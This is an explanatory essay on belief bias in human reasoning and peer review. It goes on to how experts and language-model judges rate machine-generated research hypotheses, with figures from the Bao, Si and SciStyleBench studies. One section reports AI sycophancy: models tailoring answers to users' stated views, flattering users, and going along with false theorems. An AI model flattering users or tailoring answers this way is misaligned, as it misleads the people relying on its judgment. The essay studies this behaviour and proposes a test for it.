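*Motivated reasoning* means reasoning towards an answer one wants. A hospital manager who can't afford more staff has a motive to blame the errors on sleep. Belief bias requires no such motive. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) points out that people show it even when reasoning about whether roses are flowers, which matters little to them.

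### Believable conclusions and invalid arguments

Psychologists usually study belief bias with syllogisms, arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises. A syllogism is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave 24 students short passages about current affairs, each containing a syllogism. One of them, slightly simplified, was:

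- No addictive things are cheap.
- Some cigarettes are cheap.
- So some addictive things are not cigarettes.

The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises, because they allow every addictive thing to be an expensive cigarette. Students were told to assume that the passage was true and to accept a conclusion only if it necessarily followed, but they accepted 92% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Two further experiments, with 64 and 32 students, gave similar results.

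| Argument | Accepted in experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 8% | 13% | 6% |

Students paid attention to logic, but mostly when they disbelieved the conclusion. In the first experiment, validity raised acceptance by 38 points for unbelievable conclusions and not at all for believable ones. The bias also appeared in a group that saw only the premises, so the surrounding prose didn't cause it. It persisted in the third experiment, where the instructions put more emphasis on logical necessity.

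In the second experiment, 48 students explained their answers aloud. When the argument was valid but its conclusion unbelievable, 24 of the 25 students who mentioned both premises accepted the argument, compared with 5 of the 23 who didn't mention both. This suggests that some students never worked through the argument. But people can invent reasons for an answer they have already chosen, so these explanations may not describe how the students reached their answers.

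Evans and colleagues proposed two main explanations. People may accept a conclusion they agree with and check the logic only when they disagree. Or they may always consider the logic but misunderstand what it requires. The premises about cigarettes don't contradict the conclusion, so someone who confuses "possible" with "proven" may rely on belief.

### Worse reasoning or a lower bar?

For decades, most theories held that belief affects how well people reason. In 2010, Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit argued that belief changes only how readily people call an argument "valid".

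Their argument depends on how researchers measure reasoning ability. Suppose a person calls an argument valid when it feels stronger than some threshold. The felt strength follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for invalid arguments and on 1 for valid ones. With a low threshold of −0.5, the person accepts 93% of valid arguments and 69% of invalid ones, a gap of 24 points. With a high threshold of 0.5, they accept 69% and 31%, a gap of 38 points. The gap has grown although the person is no better at telling the two kinds apart. If people use the low threshold for believable conclusions and the high one for unbelievable ones, they will seem to reason better about conclusions they disbelieve.

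Applying this model to the third experiment's acceptance rates doesn't entirely remove the difference. The model puts valid and invalid arguments about 0.9 standard deviations apart when the conclusions were believable and 1.6 apart when they weren't. However, these rates combine many people's answers, which can distort the estimates.

Karl Christoph Klauer and David Kellen disputed Dube and colleagues' analysis in 2011. Trippas and colleagues later reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants, using a model that allows for differences between people and between arguments. They found that, overall, believability didn't affect people's ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones, but it did seem to affect some people, depending on how well they reasoned. *The neural correlates of belief bias* cites earlier work in which belief affected accuracy among people with higher cognitive ability,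 with complex syllogisms and when there was no time limit.

Another approach is to show people two arguments and ask which one is valid, so that a general readiness to say "valid" can't affect their answers. *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* reports no belief bias when both arguments were fully visible. When participants could see only one set of premises at a time, they judged unbelievable conclusions more accurately. So belief sometimes affects the quality of reasoning.

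If belief only lowers a rater's threshold for accepting a hypothesis, believable hypotheses will be rated too highly as a group, but the rater may still rank them correctly against one another. If belief makes the rater overlook flaws, the ranking will be wrong too, and subtracting points from all the believable hypotheses won't fix it.

### Judging studies by their results

In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper had supporters and opponents of capital punishment read about two invented studies. One found that the death penalty deterred murder, and the other found that it didn't. The researchers switched which method went with which result, so that neither method always supported the same side. Both groups thought the study supporting their own view was better conducted.

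Hypotheses that match people's beliefs probably seem more plausible partly because people scrutinize them less. Edwards and Smith (1996) found that people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and then judged them weaker. It is sensible to examine a surprising claim closely, but people who check only the claims they dislike will miss the flaws in the others.

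Mahoney tested whether reviewers for scientific journals do the same. He asked 75 reviewers to assess a short paper on whether rewarding children for an activity later reduces their interest in it, and received 67 reviews. The reviewers worked for a journal that promoted behaviourist methods, and behaviourists generally denied that rewards had this effect. Everyone read the same introduction and methods, and the reviewers didn't know who had written the paper, so reputation couldn't affect their assessments.

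One group read results that favoured rewards. A second group saw the same graph with the labels of two curves swapped, so the results went against rewards. Reviewers rated the paper on scales that Mahoney scored from 0 to 6.

| Rating | Results favouring rewards | Results against rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the topic | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| Methods | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Presentation of data | 4.3 | 2.6 |
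| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Recommendation to publish | 3.2 | 1.8 |

The difference in the methods ratings is the most revealing, because the methods were identical. A third group, which saw no results, rated the methods 3.4.

The paper also accidentally said that the researchers had divided eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. Of the reviewers who read favourable results, 3 of 12 (25%) noticed this error, compared with 10 of 14 (71%) of those who read unfavourable ones. If one more reviewer in the first group had noticed it, the difference would no longer have been statistically significant.

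Another weakness of the experiment is that Mahoney inferred the reviewers' beliefs from their connection with the journal and had no comparison group of reviewers who opposed behaviourism. Without one, he couldn't rule out that reviewers of any belief would have found the unfavourable results less convincing.

The reviewers also disagreed with one another. The agreement between their ratings of the methods was 0.03, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but on average they had expected it to be 0.69. When ratings vary this much, a small study can easily produce a large difference by chance.

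A larger experiment found a similar pattern but did not test reviewers' prior beliefs. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), from the science editors' association EASE, summarizes a trial in which 210 reviewers assessed a paper reporting either a positive finding or no difference. Reviewers of the no-difference version found more errors and gave the methods lower scores. They may have done so because reviewers prefer positive results. That preference is a less likely explanation for Mahoney's result, because his two main versions both reported a clear difference between the groups of children.

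*The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (Koehler, 1993) came closer to a complete test by including scientists on both sides of a dispute. According to the blog post *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), the dispute was over extrasensory perception, and Koehler found the scientists through parapsychological and sceptical organizations. The scientists rated research reports higher in quality when the reports agreed with their beliefs. Advanced science students did the same in a laboratory experiment, and the effect was larger among those with stronger beliefs.

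More recent results are consistent with this. In *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, Masnick and Zimmerman had 94 people predict a study's outcome before reading about it. Those who predicted correctly rated its methods more highly and found its results more interesting. Expertise doesn't seem to prevent the effect. In a conference abstract, *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations*, Doebel and Hassani (2023) reported that beliefs about a hypothesis influenced psychological scientists' evaluations more than undergraduates'.

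### When a prior belief should count

The syllogism experiments assume that people should ignore their beliefs, because the task is to say what follows from the premises. Cruz, Hayes and colleagues point out in *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?* that theories of reasoning based on probability don't need this contrast between logic and belief. In ordinary life, people are seldom certain of their premises. If a seemingly good argument leads to an absurd conclusion, they can reasonably suspect that a premise is false.

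A person estimating the probability of a hypothesis should certainly use their prior beliefs. Suppose a rater gives the hypothesis about the nurses a prior probability of 0.2, or odds of 0.25. A new study then reports a result that is three times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The new odds are

0.25 × 3 = 0.75,

which is a probability of about 0.43.

A second rater has the same prior but thinks the study probably isn't very good because the hypothesis is unlikely, and so halves the strength of the evidence to 1.5. This gives odds of 0.375, or a probability of only about 0.27. The second rater has counted the prior twice, first in the starting odds and again in discounting the study. The error grows as evidence accumulates. After five independent studies of this strength, the first rater's probability would be 0.98 and the second's 0.65.

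Halving the evidence can still be right if the rater has a separate reason to doubt the study. Suppose a sound study would produce this result 60% of the time if the hypothesis were true and 20% of the time if it were false. A badly run study would produce it 40% of the time either way. If the laboratory's record suggests a 40% chance that the study is sound, the likelihood ratio is

(0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.48 / 0.32 = 1.5.

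The correct answer is now 0.27. Two raters can therefore give the same low probability, one by mistake and the other for good reason.

A surprising result can be a reason to doubt a study. In this example, a rater with a prior of 0.2 should lower their estimate of the chance that the study is sound from 40% to about 32% after seeing the result, while a rater with a prior of 0.8 should raise it to about 46%. So scientists who agree about a study's methods beforehand can reasonably disagree about its quality afterwards, as Koehler's did. But the ratio of 1.5 already allows for the possibility that the study is unsound. A rater who used the 32% figure to discount the result again would count the prior twice, though here the error would only reduce their final probability for the hypothesis from 0.27 to 0.26.

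This defence works best when readers have to guess how carefully someone carried out a study, and is less useful when they can check for themselves. For example, readers can work out that eight children can't be divided into groups of three, whatever they believe about rewards.

When nobody has tested a hypothesis, there may be no study to discount, and a probability rating will consist mostly of prior belief. The rating isn't inflated if that belief rests on good evidence. But if ten raters learned the same belief from the same textbook, averaging their scores won't make it any better supported, because the scores look like ten independent judgments but are closer to one.

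### Scientists rating alternatives to their own hypotheses

Bao and colleagues have the most evidence on how prior beliefs affect ratings of machine-generated hypotheses. They collected 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and invited 112,101 authors to rate hypotheses related to their own papers. Language models had generated the hypotheses from only the puzzle and background in each paper. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 supplied the 25,139 sets of ratings.

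Each scientist first reviewed a summary of their paper, including their own hypotheses, and passed a short test on the rating criteria. The researchers then chose up to five hypotheses that differed from one another as much as possible. The scientists rated each one from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of truth, then said how likely they would be to study it.

Bao and colleagues used a program to measure how closely a generated hypothesis resembled the scientist's own. The program converts each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists. Texts with closer meanings get a higher similarity score, up to 1.

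| Rating | Change associated with a 0.1 rise in similarity |
|---|---|
| Probability of truth | +0.34 |
| Feasibility | +0.23 |
| Novelty | −0.32 |

Scientists were also more willing to study hypotheses that resembled their own. A 0.1 rise in similarity was associated with a 0.13-point rise in willingness, even among hypotheses that the scientist had rated equally novel, feasible and probable. Willingness was more than twice as strongly linked to the probability rating as to the feasibility or novelty rating.

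The lower novelty ratings make sense, since an idea close to a scientist's own isn't new to that scientist. They also show that scientists didn't simply rate the hypotheses they recognized higher on every measure.

The higher probability ratings could be biased or well founded. The authors had written an empirical paper on the question, and if their data supported their hypothesis, they had reason to think a similar one was more likely to be true. Authors also choose hypotheses that they already find plausible, so the original may have been better than most alternatives. Or they may have been too attached to their own idea to judge a rival fairly. All three explanations predict the same link between similarity and probability.

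The survey may have strengthened the link. Scientists had just reread their own hypotheses, so similar ones would have been easier to process. The instructions also defined probability partly as how believable a hypothesis sounds, and said that a probable one "should be intuitive". A scientist who followed this definition would have been rating how familiar a hypothesis felt as well as how likely it seemed to be true.

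The extra willingness to study similar hypotheses is a little harder to explain by beliefs about which hypotheses are true, because the analysis controls for the probability ratings. But a scientist may already have the equipment and data to pursue an idea close to their last one, which is a good practical reason to prefer it.

To separate bias from knowledge, researchers would have to find out which hypotheses were true. Suppose scientists gave an average probability of 0.6 to hypotheses like their own and 0.4 to the others. If 60% of the first group and 40% of the second later held up, their preference would have been justified. If 40% of both groups held up, similarity would have inflated the first group's ratings. Independent specialists could rate the same hypotheses more quickly, although they might share the scientists' assumptions.

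Only about 6% of the invited scientists took part. They resembled those who didn't in age, publications, citations and previous use of AI, but may have differed in their opinion of AI. They knew that a language model had written the hypotheses. Scientists with more citations were less willing to study the hypotheses but didn't rate their quality lower, so attitudes to AI may have more influence on whether scientists pursue an idea than on whether they think it is true.

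### Do models agree with the scientists?

Bao and colleagues also had three language models rate the hypotheses on the same scales. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any criterion. A correlation of 0.35 means one set of ratings can account for about 12% of the variation in the other.

Part of the problem was that the models gave most hypotheses similar scores, a little above the middle of the scale. Asking them to use extreme scores helped only slightly. When instead asked which of two hypotheses was more probable, the models agreed with the scientist about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But their answers could change when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning.

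A model usually agreed more with a scientist when the researchers gave it the scientist's own hypotheses and told it to judge from the scientist's perspective. This makes the model better at predicting the scientist's ratings, but not necessarily better at recognizing true hypotheses. If the scientist is biased towards familiar ideas, the model can agree more by copying that bias.

The same concern applies to the reward model that Bao and colleagues trained on the ratings, because its instructions also included the scientist's own hypotheses. In biology and social science, it chose the hypothesis the scientist had rated more probable 67% of the time, compared with 55% for the best existing reward model. Some of this gain may come from learning that scientists favour ideas like their own.

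### Models that adopt the user's beliefs

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tailor answers to the user's views at the expense of accuracy. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues had five AI assistants comment on arguments. The assistants commented more positively on the same argument when the user said they liked it, and more negatively when the user said they disliked it. The researchers also found that people comparing answers tended to prefer those that matched the user's beliefs. Developers train models on comparisons like these, so the training can reward agreement.

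The problem continued in later models. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because it had made the model too flattering and agreeable. Later that year, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants in their experiments rated the sycophantic answers higher in quality. Developers therefore can't rely on user ratings to reveal the problem, and training on those ratings may make it worse.

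Sycophancy can also affect technical work. In the 2025 BrokenMath study, Ivo Petrov and colleagues altered theorems to make them false and asked models to prove them. GPT-5 did best but still went along with the false claim 29% of the time. Someone who asks a model to explain why broken sleep causes the nurses' errors is also presenting an untested hypothesis as settled. If the hypothesis is wrong, there is no proof or counterexample to expose the mistake, as there would be for a false theorem.

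Language models can show belief bias even when the user expresses no opinion. In 2024 Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues reported that models, like people, were more likely to call an invalid argument valid if its conclusion was believable. In 2025 Marco Valentino and colleagues found that models similarly confused plausibility with validity, and reduced this bias in some models by adjusting their internal activity while they processed the argument. Newer models may do better on short syllogisms, which have definite answers, but that wouldn't show that they can judge the evidence for a research hypothesis separately from how familiar its conclusion is.

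A model's nearest equivalent to a prior belief is what its training text makes likely, and scientific papers report effects more often than they report finding none. All 26 models that Bao and colleagues tested proposed fewer hypotheses that predicted no effect than the scientists did. A model trained on similar text and used to judge hypotheses might also underrate those that predict no effect, though Bao and colleagues didn't test this.

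A laboratory that uses a model to judge hypotheses can check it for sycophancy by having it score each hypothesis twice, once when told that the user believes the hypothesis and once when told that the user doubts it. Any consistent difference between the scores must come from the user's stated opinion. The model may be right to give that opinion some weight if it reflects expert knowledge, but a laboratory that wants an independent judgment should leave the user's opinion out of the prompt.

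## Expert judgment and machine-generated research ideas

A laboratory that doubts a model's ratings can ask specialists instead. It has some reason to trust them, since neuroscience experts were the only group in the 2008 experiments that irrelevant brain detail didn't persuade. But those experts were judging claims in their own field. People who rate research ideas often have to judge ideas outside their specialty, and they may have dozens to review.

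### What expertise protects against

In *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019), Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor tested how far expertise protects against the appeal of irrelevant detail. They asked 580 people with graduate training in one of six sciences or in philosophy to judge explanations, some of which contained irrelevant detail from a more fundamental science. Like lay people, the scientists gave higher ratings to explanations with this detail when the finding came from outside their own field. They were less likely to show this bias within their field.

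So general scientific training doesn't seem to be enough to recognise when a sentence explains nothing. A biologist knows that a sentence about testosterone doesn't explain a lizard's behaviour, but may not know whether a sentence about quarks explains anything in physics. The comparison is less precise than the total of 580 suggests, because those people were split among seven groups of specialists, with about 80 in each. The underlying effect is also in some doubt, since three preregistered experiments in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?* (2025) failed to reproduce it.

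Knowing a subject can also make people overconfident. In *The Curse of Expertise* (2016), Matthew Fisher and Frank Keil asked people how well they could explain various topics, then had them write full explanations, as in the zipper experiments. More educated people judged themselves accurately on topics that were merely familiar, but overestimated how well they could explain topics related to their college major. A third experiment traced this to forgetting. People remembered having learned the material but didn't realize how much detail they had lost. Because these people had only studied the subjects at college, the result is less worrying for working researchers, who use the details every week, than for a rater who last worked on sleep fifteen years ago.

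Time pressure also affects expert judgment. Weisberg and colleagues cite evidence that people tend to prefer explanations that refer to a purpose, even for natural phenomena that have none. In 2013 Deborah Kelemen, Joshua Rottman and Rebecca Seston tested whether physical scientists at leading American universities share this tendency. The scientists judged whether explanations were true or false, including false ones such as that trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe. Those who had to answer quickly accepted more of these false explanations than those who could take their time, although they still did well on the control questions. The scientists accepted fewer than students and other adults did, but no fewer than humanities scholars, so the benefit may come from long education in general.

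Subject knowledge, skill in judging arguments and time to think guard against different mistakes. A sleep scientist knows whether the prefrontal cortex is likely to be involved when nurses lose track of doses. A philosopher may not, but can see that "nocturnal dosing syndrome" is only a new name for making errors at night. Either could miss both problems with little time for each of forty hypotheses.

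None of this makes someone good at predicting which untested ideas will work. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, define expertise as knowledge that leads to superior, reproducible performance, and say it emerges only under certain conditions. Kahneman and Klein (2009) named two of them, a reasonably regular environment and enough feedback to learn its regularities. Researchers get plenty of feedback on their own ideas, but little on the proposals they turn down.

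### Experts rate a model's ideas

The best-known test of expert ratings comes from natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers to write ideas and 79 to review ideas, with some doing both. The reviewers didn't know which ideas came from a model, unlike the scientists in Bao and colleagues' survey. The machine-generated ideas came from a program built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from mid-2024. For each topic, the program looked up related papers, generated 4,000 rough ideas, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. A language model then rewrote all the human and machine-generated ideas in a common style.

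All the ideas were about prompting, the wording of instructions to a language model, and covered seven topics. The study compared human ideas with two sets of AI ideas, one chosen automatically and one reranked by a person (*How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, 2026). *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports average novelty ratings of 5.64 out of 10 for AI ideas and 4.84 for human ones. On the closely matched form that reviewers used a year later, 5 meant an incremental idea and 6 meant one that was probably original enough for a new paper.

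The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) reports that ideas reviewers in this study found more novel also tended to seem less feasible. A program's ideas can seem original partly because a researcher would have rejected them as impractical, so a high novelty score alone is not a reason to prefer them.

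### What happened when people carried out the ideas

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, the same team (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether the ratings held up by recruiting researchers to turn the ideas into finished projects. Each researcher chose preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them, without knowing whether a person or a model had proposed it. They had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper. Forty-three finished, 19 with human ideas and 24 with AI ideas, after an average of 103 hours' work. A new group of 58 experts wrote 181 blind reviews.

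| Average rating (1–10) | Human ideas: before → after | AI ideas: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell further than scores for the human ideas on all four measures, and chance is unlikely to explain any of the differences. The AI ideas started 0.8 to 1.2 points ahead and finished 0.2 to 0.7 points behind.

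The study shows that the AI ideas lost their advantage, but not that the human ideas were better. When each idea counts once, the human ideas' final lead isn't statistically significant on any measure. It becomes significant on most measures if every review counts separately, but four reviews of one paper aren't four independent pieces of evidence about human and AI ideas.

The first ratings also barely predicted which ideas would do well. The correlation between an idea's overall rating before and after execution was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. For excitement ratings of AI ideas, it was −0.32, meaning that proposals rated more exciting tended to become papers rated less exciting. With so few ideas, each correlation could be off by about 0.4 in either direction, and differences in skill among the people executing the ideas would weaken any real relationship.

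On average, the reviewers expected human ideas to score 4.83 for effectiveness, and the finished papers scored 4.78. Their average forecast for AI ideas was nearly two points too high. This may be because they had learned what to expect from proposals by people, and the cues they relied on were less informative in proposals by a model.

### Did style inflate the first ratings?

Between the two ratings, each idea received a new text, a new author, experimental results and a new set of reviewers, so the results fit several explanations. One is that the AI ideas had impressed reviewers with their prose, and the experiments then revealed their weaknesses.

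Regression to the mean explains little of the fall, because the team assigned ideas at random rather than picking those with the best first ratings. The AI ideas that people carried out had averaged 5.78 for novelty, close to the 5.64 in the original study. Lucky selection might account for about 0.1 of the 1.05 points they lost.

A different kind of selection could have had a larger effect. The AI ideas had won a tournament among thousands, while the researchers wrote theirs one at a time. If the same superficial features raised an idea's score with both the ranking program and the human reviewers, the tournament would have selected ideas that looked better than they were. A second panel reading the same proposals would make the same mistake, so only running the experiments would reveal it.

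Changes made while carrying out the ideas explain little of the fall in scores for AI ideas. Executors could alter the details of an experiment but not the proposed method, and they made an average of 2.9 changes per human idea and 3.1 per AI idea. Reviewers rated the two groups of papers about equally on faithfulness to the original plans and on code quality. In six AI ideas but no human ones, the executor replaced a planned evaluation by people with a cheaper automatic one, which could have lowered the scores. One of these proposals had earned high marks for excitement partly because it promised to recruit native speakers of several languages, and a reviewer of the finished paper complained that nobody had checked the results by hand. But the average fall for AI ideas was slightly larger when all six were left out.

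There is better evidence that some flaws only became visible when the ideas were executed. Many of the first reviewers gave scores that depended on an assumption, as when one wrote of an AI idea, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Almost all the later reviewers discussed how well the method had worked, and they also noticed missing comparisons, high computing costs and poorly chosen measures. An AI idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks", for instance, turned out to be little better than telling the model to be empathetic. Another proposal relied on a dataset that doesn't exist, which a careful reader might have discovered without running anything.

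The fall in novelty ratings is harder to explain this way, because an experiment can show that a method fails but doesn't normally show that somebody else thought of it first. If the original wording had made familiar ideas sound new, a plainer account by a different author could have removed that impression. But disappointment with other aspects of an idea might also have lowered its novelty rating. Ideas whose overall ratings fell the most also tended to have the largest falls in novelty, with a correlation of 0.81 between the two changes.

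The rewriting of the proposals in a common style is also evidence against polish as a simple explanation. If the rewriting worked, human and AI ideas were about equally polished when the first reviewers saw them, and both lost that polish when the executors wrote their own papers. Scores for both should then have fallen by similar amounts, but the human ideas' scores barely changed on three of the four measures. The rewriting would have kept the proposals' content, including promises such as the one to recruit native speakers. A model can make such a promise effortlessly, and it is little evidence that the method works. Si and colleagues showed that experts had overrated the AI ideas, but their study can't show that style was the reason. Missing results and overlooked flaws seem likelier to explain most of the fall.

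### Separating the explanations

A better test would have different reviewers rate five versions of each idea, adding one change at a time.

| Version | What a change in ratings would measure |
|---|---|
| The original proposal, rated by a new panel | Regression and differences between panels |
| The same proposal, reworded by a researcher | Wording |
| The reworded proposal with the executor's changes | Changes to the experiment |
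| The paper's introduction and methods, written before the results are known | Flaws that appear once somebody works out the details |
| The full paper | The results |

How much further the AI ideas' ratings fall than the human ideas' ratings is what matters at each step. If wording had inflated the first ratings, the AI ideas' lead would shrink at the second version, before anyone had run an experiment. If the lead shrank only at the last version, the reviewers had wrongly expected the methods to work. Executors would have to write the fourth version before seeing any results, because they may describe a method less enthusiastically if they know it failed.

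Reviews are fairly cheap compared with experiments. Si and colleagues paid $50 for each one, so four reviews of five versions of 43 ideas would cost $43,000. The executors cost roughly $114,000 at $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus each, not counting computing. The team has released its data, so other researchers could compare the first two versions without repeating any experiments. But they would probably want more than 43 ideas, since most effects of wording in earlier studies were a fraction of a point.

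Using the same executor for every idea would remove another source of noise. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) describes a study in which people rated generated ideas for coherence, feasibility, novelty and promise, and the same automated system then tried to turn each idea into a short research note. A language model compared the notes without being told which method had produced each idea. This is much cheaper than hiring researchers, but a weak automated system could make a good idea look bad, and a model again makes the final judgment.

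### Studies from 2026

The execution study used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was more than two years old by late 2026, so its results provide little evidence about what current models can propose. The newer studies used other models, but they were also designed to answer different questions.

In *Beyond Better Ideas*, Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that people develop with an AI. Thirty-five student teams wrote 70 one-page proposals, some working with an AI and some only with other people. Human reviewers rated the two groups almost identically, at 3.45 and 3.41 out of 5. The comparison could have missed a benefit or harm from the AI, because the estimate of the difference is imprecise and the two kinds of team worked on the same research question in only one case out of 20. The paper names the four models used as judges but not the AI the students used.

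Revising the proposals for a week raised both groups' scores by 0.18 points on average. Novelty rose by 0.21 points but feasibility by only 0.03. The teams may have found more original ideas or learned to present the same ideas as more original.

*Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, Marini and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the most favourable expert ratings. Its system, ExperiGen, proposes a hypothesis, tests it on existing data and revises it. By default it runs on Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model from 2025. Five senior academics reviewed 25 of its hypotheses about what makes online arguments persuasive, and rated 88% of them at least moderately novel. They judged 76% worth pursuing according to the main text, or 70% according to the abstract, but only 76% corresponds to a whole number of hypotheses (19 of 25).

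The academics had no human-written hypotheses for comparison, and each hypothesis seems to have received only one rating. But they saw the full experimental designs, and the system had already discarded hypotheses that failed its statistical tests, so high ratings were more justified than they would be for an untested idea described in a paragraph. The novelty ratings may still have been generous. When the researchers searched the literature for all the system's significant findings, on this topic and others, they found that about 40% were missing from earlier peer-reviewed work. The ratings and the 40% figure don't strictly conflict, because they cover different sets of hypotheses and a partly known finding can still count as moderately novel.

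One of ExperiGen's hypotheses, that a centred web form with a soft shadow would attract more sign-ups, also passed a real test. When a company showed the new design to half its visitors, that design received 15,100 sign-ups, compared with 3,400 for the old one. This is good evidence for the design, but it is not evidence about the academics' judgment, because they had rated hypotheses about persuasion.

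Two other studies found the opposite of the 2024 result. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026), an expert compared 30 generated ideas with 30 ideas already accepted as novel, without knowing which was which. The expert preferred the accepted idea in every pair and judged none of the generated ones novel. But this was one person's judgment, and 25 of the pairs were ones that a model judge had got wrong.

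*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models, including fast, cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, write research proposals using only papers published by the end of 2025. It then compared the proposals with papers that researchers published in 2026. In a blind review, experts preferred the human papers, and proposals that resembled no human paper did worst. In the experts' view, at least, the unusual proposals were mostly weaker ideas rather than opportunities that everyone else had missed.

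The two studies compared AI proposals with different kinds of human ideas, so the change since 2024 doesn't mean that models have become worse. The first study used ideas that researchers had written for it. *IdeaTaste* used published work, which leaves out most of the ideas that researchers tried and abandoned. That gives the human side an advantage, especially on expected success, where the AI proposals trailed the most. They trailed least on presentation, so a reviewer who used the quality of the writing to guess which proposals would succeed would have underestimated the gap.

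## Language models as judges of hypotheses

Si and colleagues paid $50 a review. At that rate, having four experts rate each of 500 hypotheses would cost $100,000. A model judge costs far less, so a laboratory has good reason to use one for the first round of screening. Bao and colleagues found that models' ratings agreed only loosely with scientists' ratings, but that doesn't show what influences the models' ratings. Researchers can find out by running the fixed-substance experiment with a model as the rater.

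### Fifteen versions of each idea

Ji and colleagues did this on a large scale with SciStyleBench, which they released in August 2026. They took 600 ideas from papers at two machine-learning conferences, in fields ranging from biology to economics. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, then rewrote each idea in 14 ways, making 15 versions with the original.

| Group | Versions |
|---|---|
| Controls | Original; paraphrase; plain (without rhetoric) |
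| Style only | Verbose; grand narrative; overconfident; emphasis on novelty; emphasis on applications |
| Substance | Hollow (support removed); flawed (faulty logic added); enriched (information added) |
| Mixtures | Hollow with grand and novel framing; flawed and overconfident; enriched and verbose; grand, novel and applied framing together |

Judges scored every version for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity in three settings: with no literature, with titles and abstracts from a fixed pool in the idea's field, and with the 50 papers most relevant to the idea. All versions of an idea came with the same papers in the same order, so differences in the papers couldn't explain differences in scores.

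Four of the six judges were general-purpose models (Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-27B, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V3.2), and two were specialized for reviewing papers. None was among the most capable models of its time.

### What the three measures capture

The *Substance Recognition Rate* is the share of pairs in which the judge gives the better idea a higher score. Each pair compares an enriched idea with a plain one, a plain idea with a hollow one, or a plain idea with a flawed one. A tie counts as a failure, so a judge that gives every idea the same score gets 0, and a rate of 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean the judge is guessing.

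The *Adversarial Win Rate* is the same kind of share, but for pairs in which the strong idea is in plain prose and the weak idea is in persuasive prose.

The *Style Bias Index* is an average over ideas and scoring dimensions. For each one, it takes the size of

[J(styled) − J(plain)] − [J(paraphrase) − J(plain)],

where J is the judge's score. The two J(plain) terms cancel, which leaves the absolute difference J(styled) − J(paraphrase). The plain version therefore has no effect on the index.

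The index ignores the sign of each difference, so it measures how much scores change with style, not whether style raises them. If a verbose version scores one point above the paraphrase for one idea and one point below it for another, the index is 1, even though verbosity made no difference on average.

Random variation also adds to the index. If a judge's scores for the same text have a standard deviation of σ, two independent scores will differ by 2σ/√π on average, or about 1.13σ. A judge unaffected by style but with a σ of 0.5 would still get an index of 0.56.

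### How the judges did

Across the four general-purpose judges and the three settings, the index averaged 0.566, the recognition rate 0.504 and the win rate 0.554. So in almost half of the adversarial pairs, the weak idea in persuasive prose scored at least as high as the strong idea in plain prose.

Much of this comes from one judge, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. It had an index of 1.354 without literature and recognized the better idea in only 2% of pairs. The other three judges averaged about 0.43, 0.62 and 0.70.

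A low index can also be misleading. OpenReviewer, one of the specialized judges, had an index of 0.078 with the fixed pool of papers, but its recognition and win rates were both zero. Ji and colleagues attribute this to its giving nearly every idea the same score. The general-purpose judges showed a milder version of this problem when they received the 50 most relevant papers. Their average index fell from 0.73 to 0.32, but their recognition rate also fell, from 0.54 to 0.44, so the papers seem to have made their scores more uniform but no better.

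Style affected clarity scores most, with an index of 1.185, followed by feasibility scores at 0.702. The effect on clarity may be justified, since verbose text can be less clear. The effect on feasibility is harder to justify, because a grander description doesn't make an experiment easier to run.

To see how style affects selection, Ji and colleagues rewrote all 600 ideas in one style at a time, ranked them, and compared the result with the ranking of the plain versions. On average, 4.6% of the top 5 changed, or about one idea in every four lists, and 15.9% of the top 30 changed, or nearly five ideas per list. The longer list may be less stable because scores are closer together around 30th place than at the top.

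### Warning the judge about style

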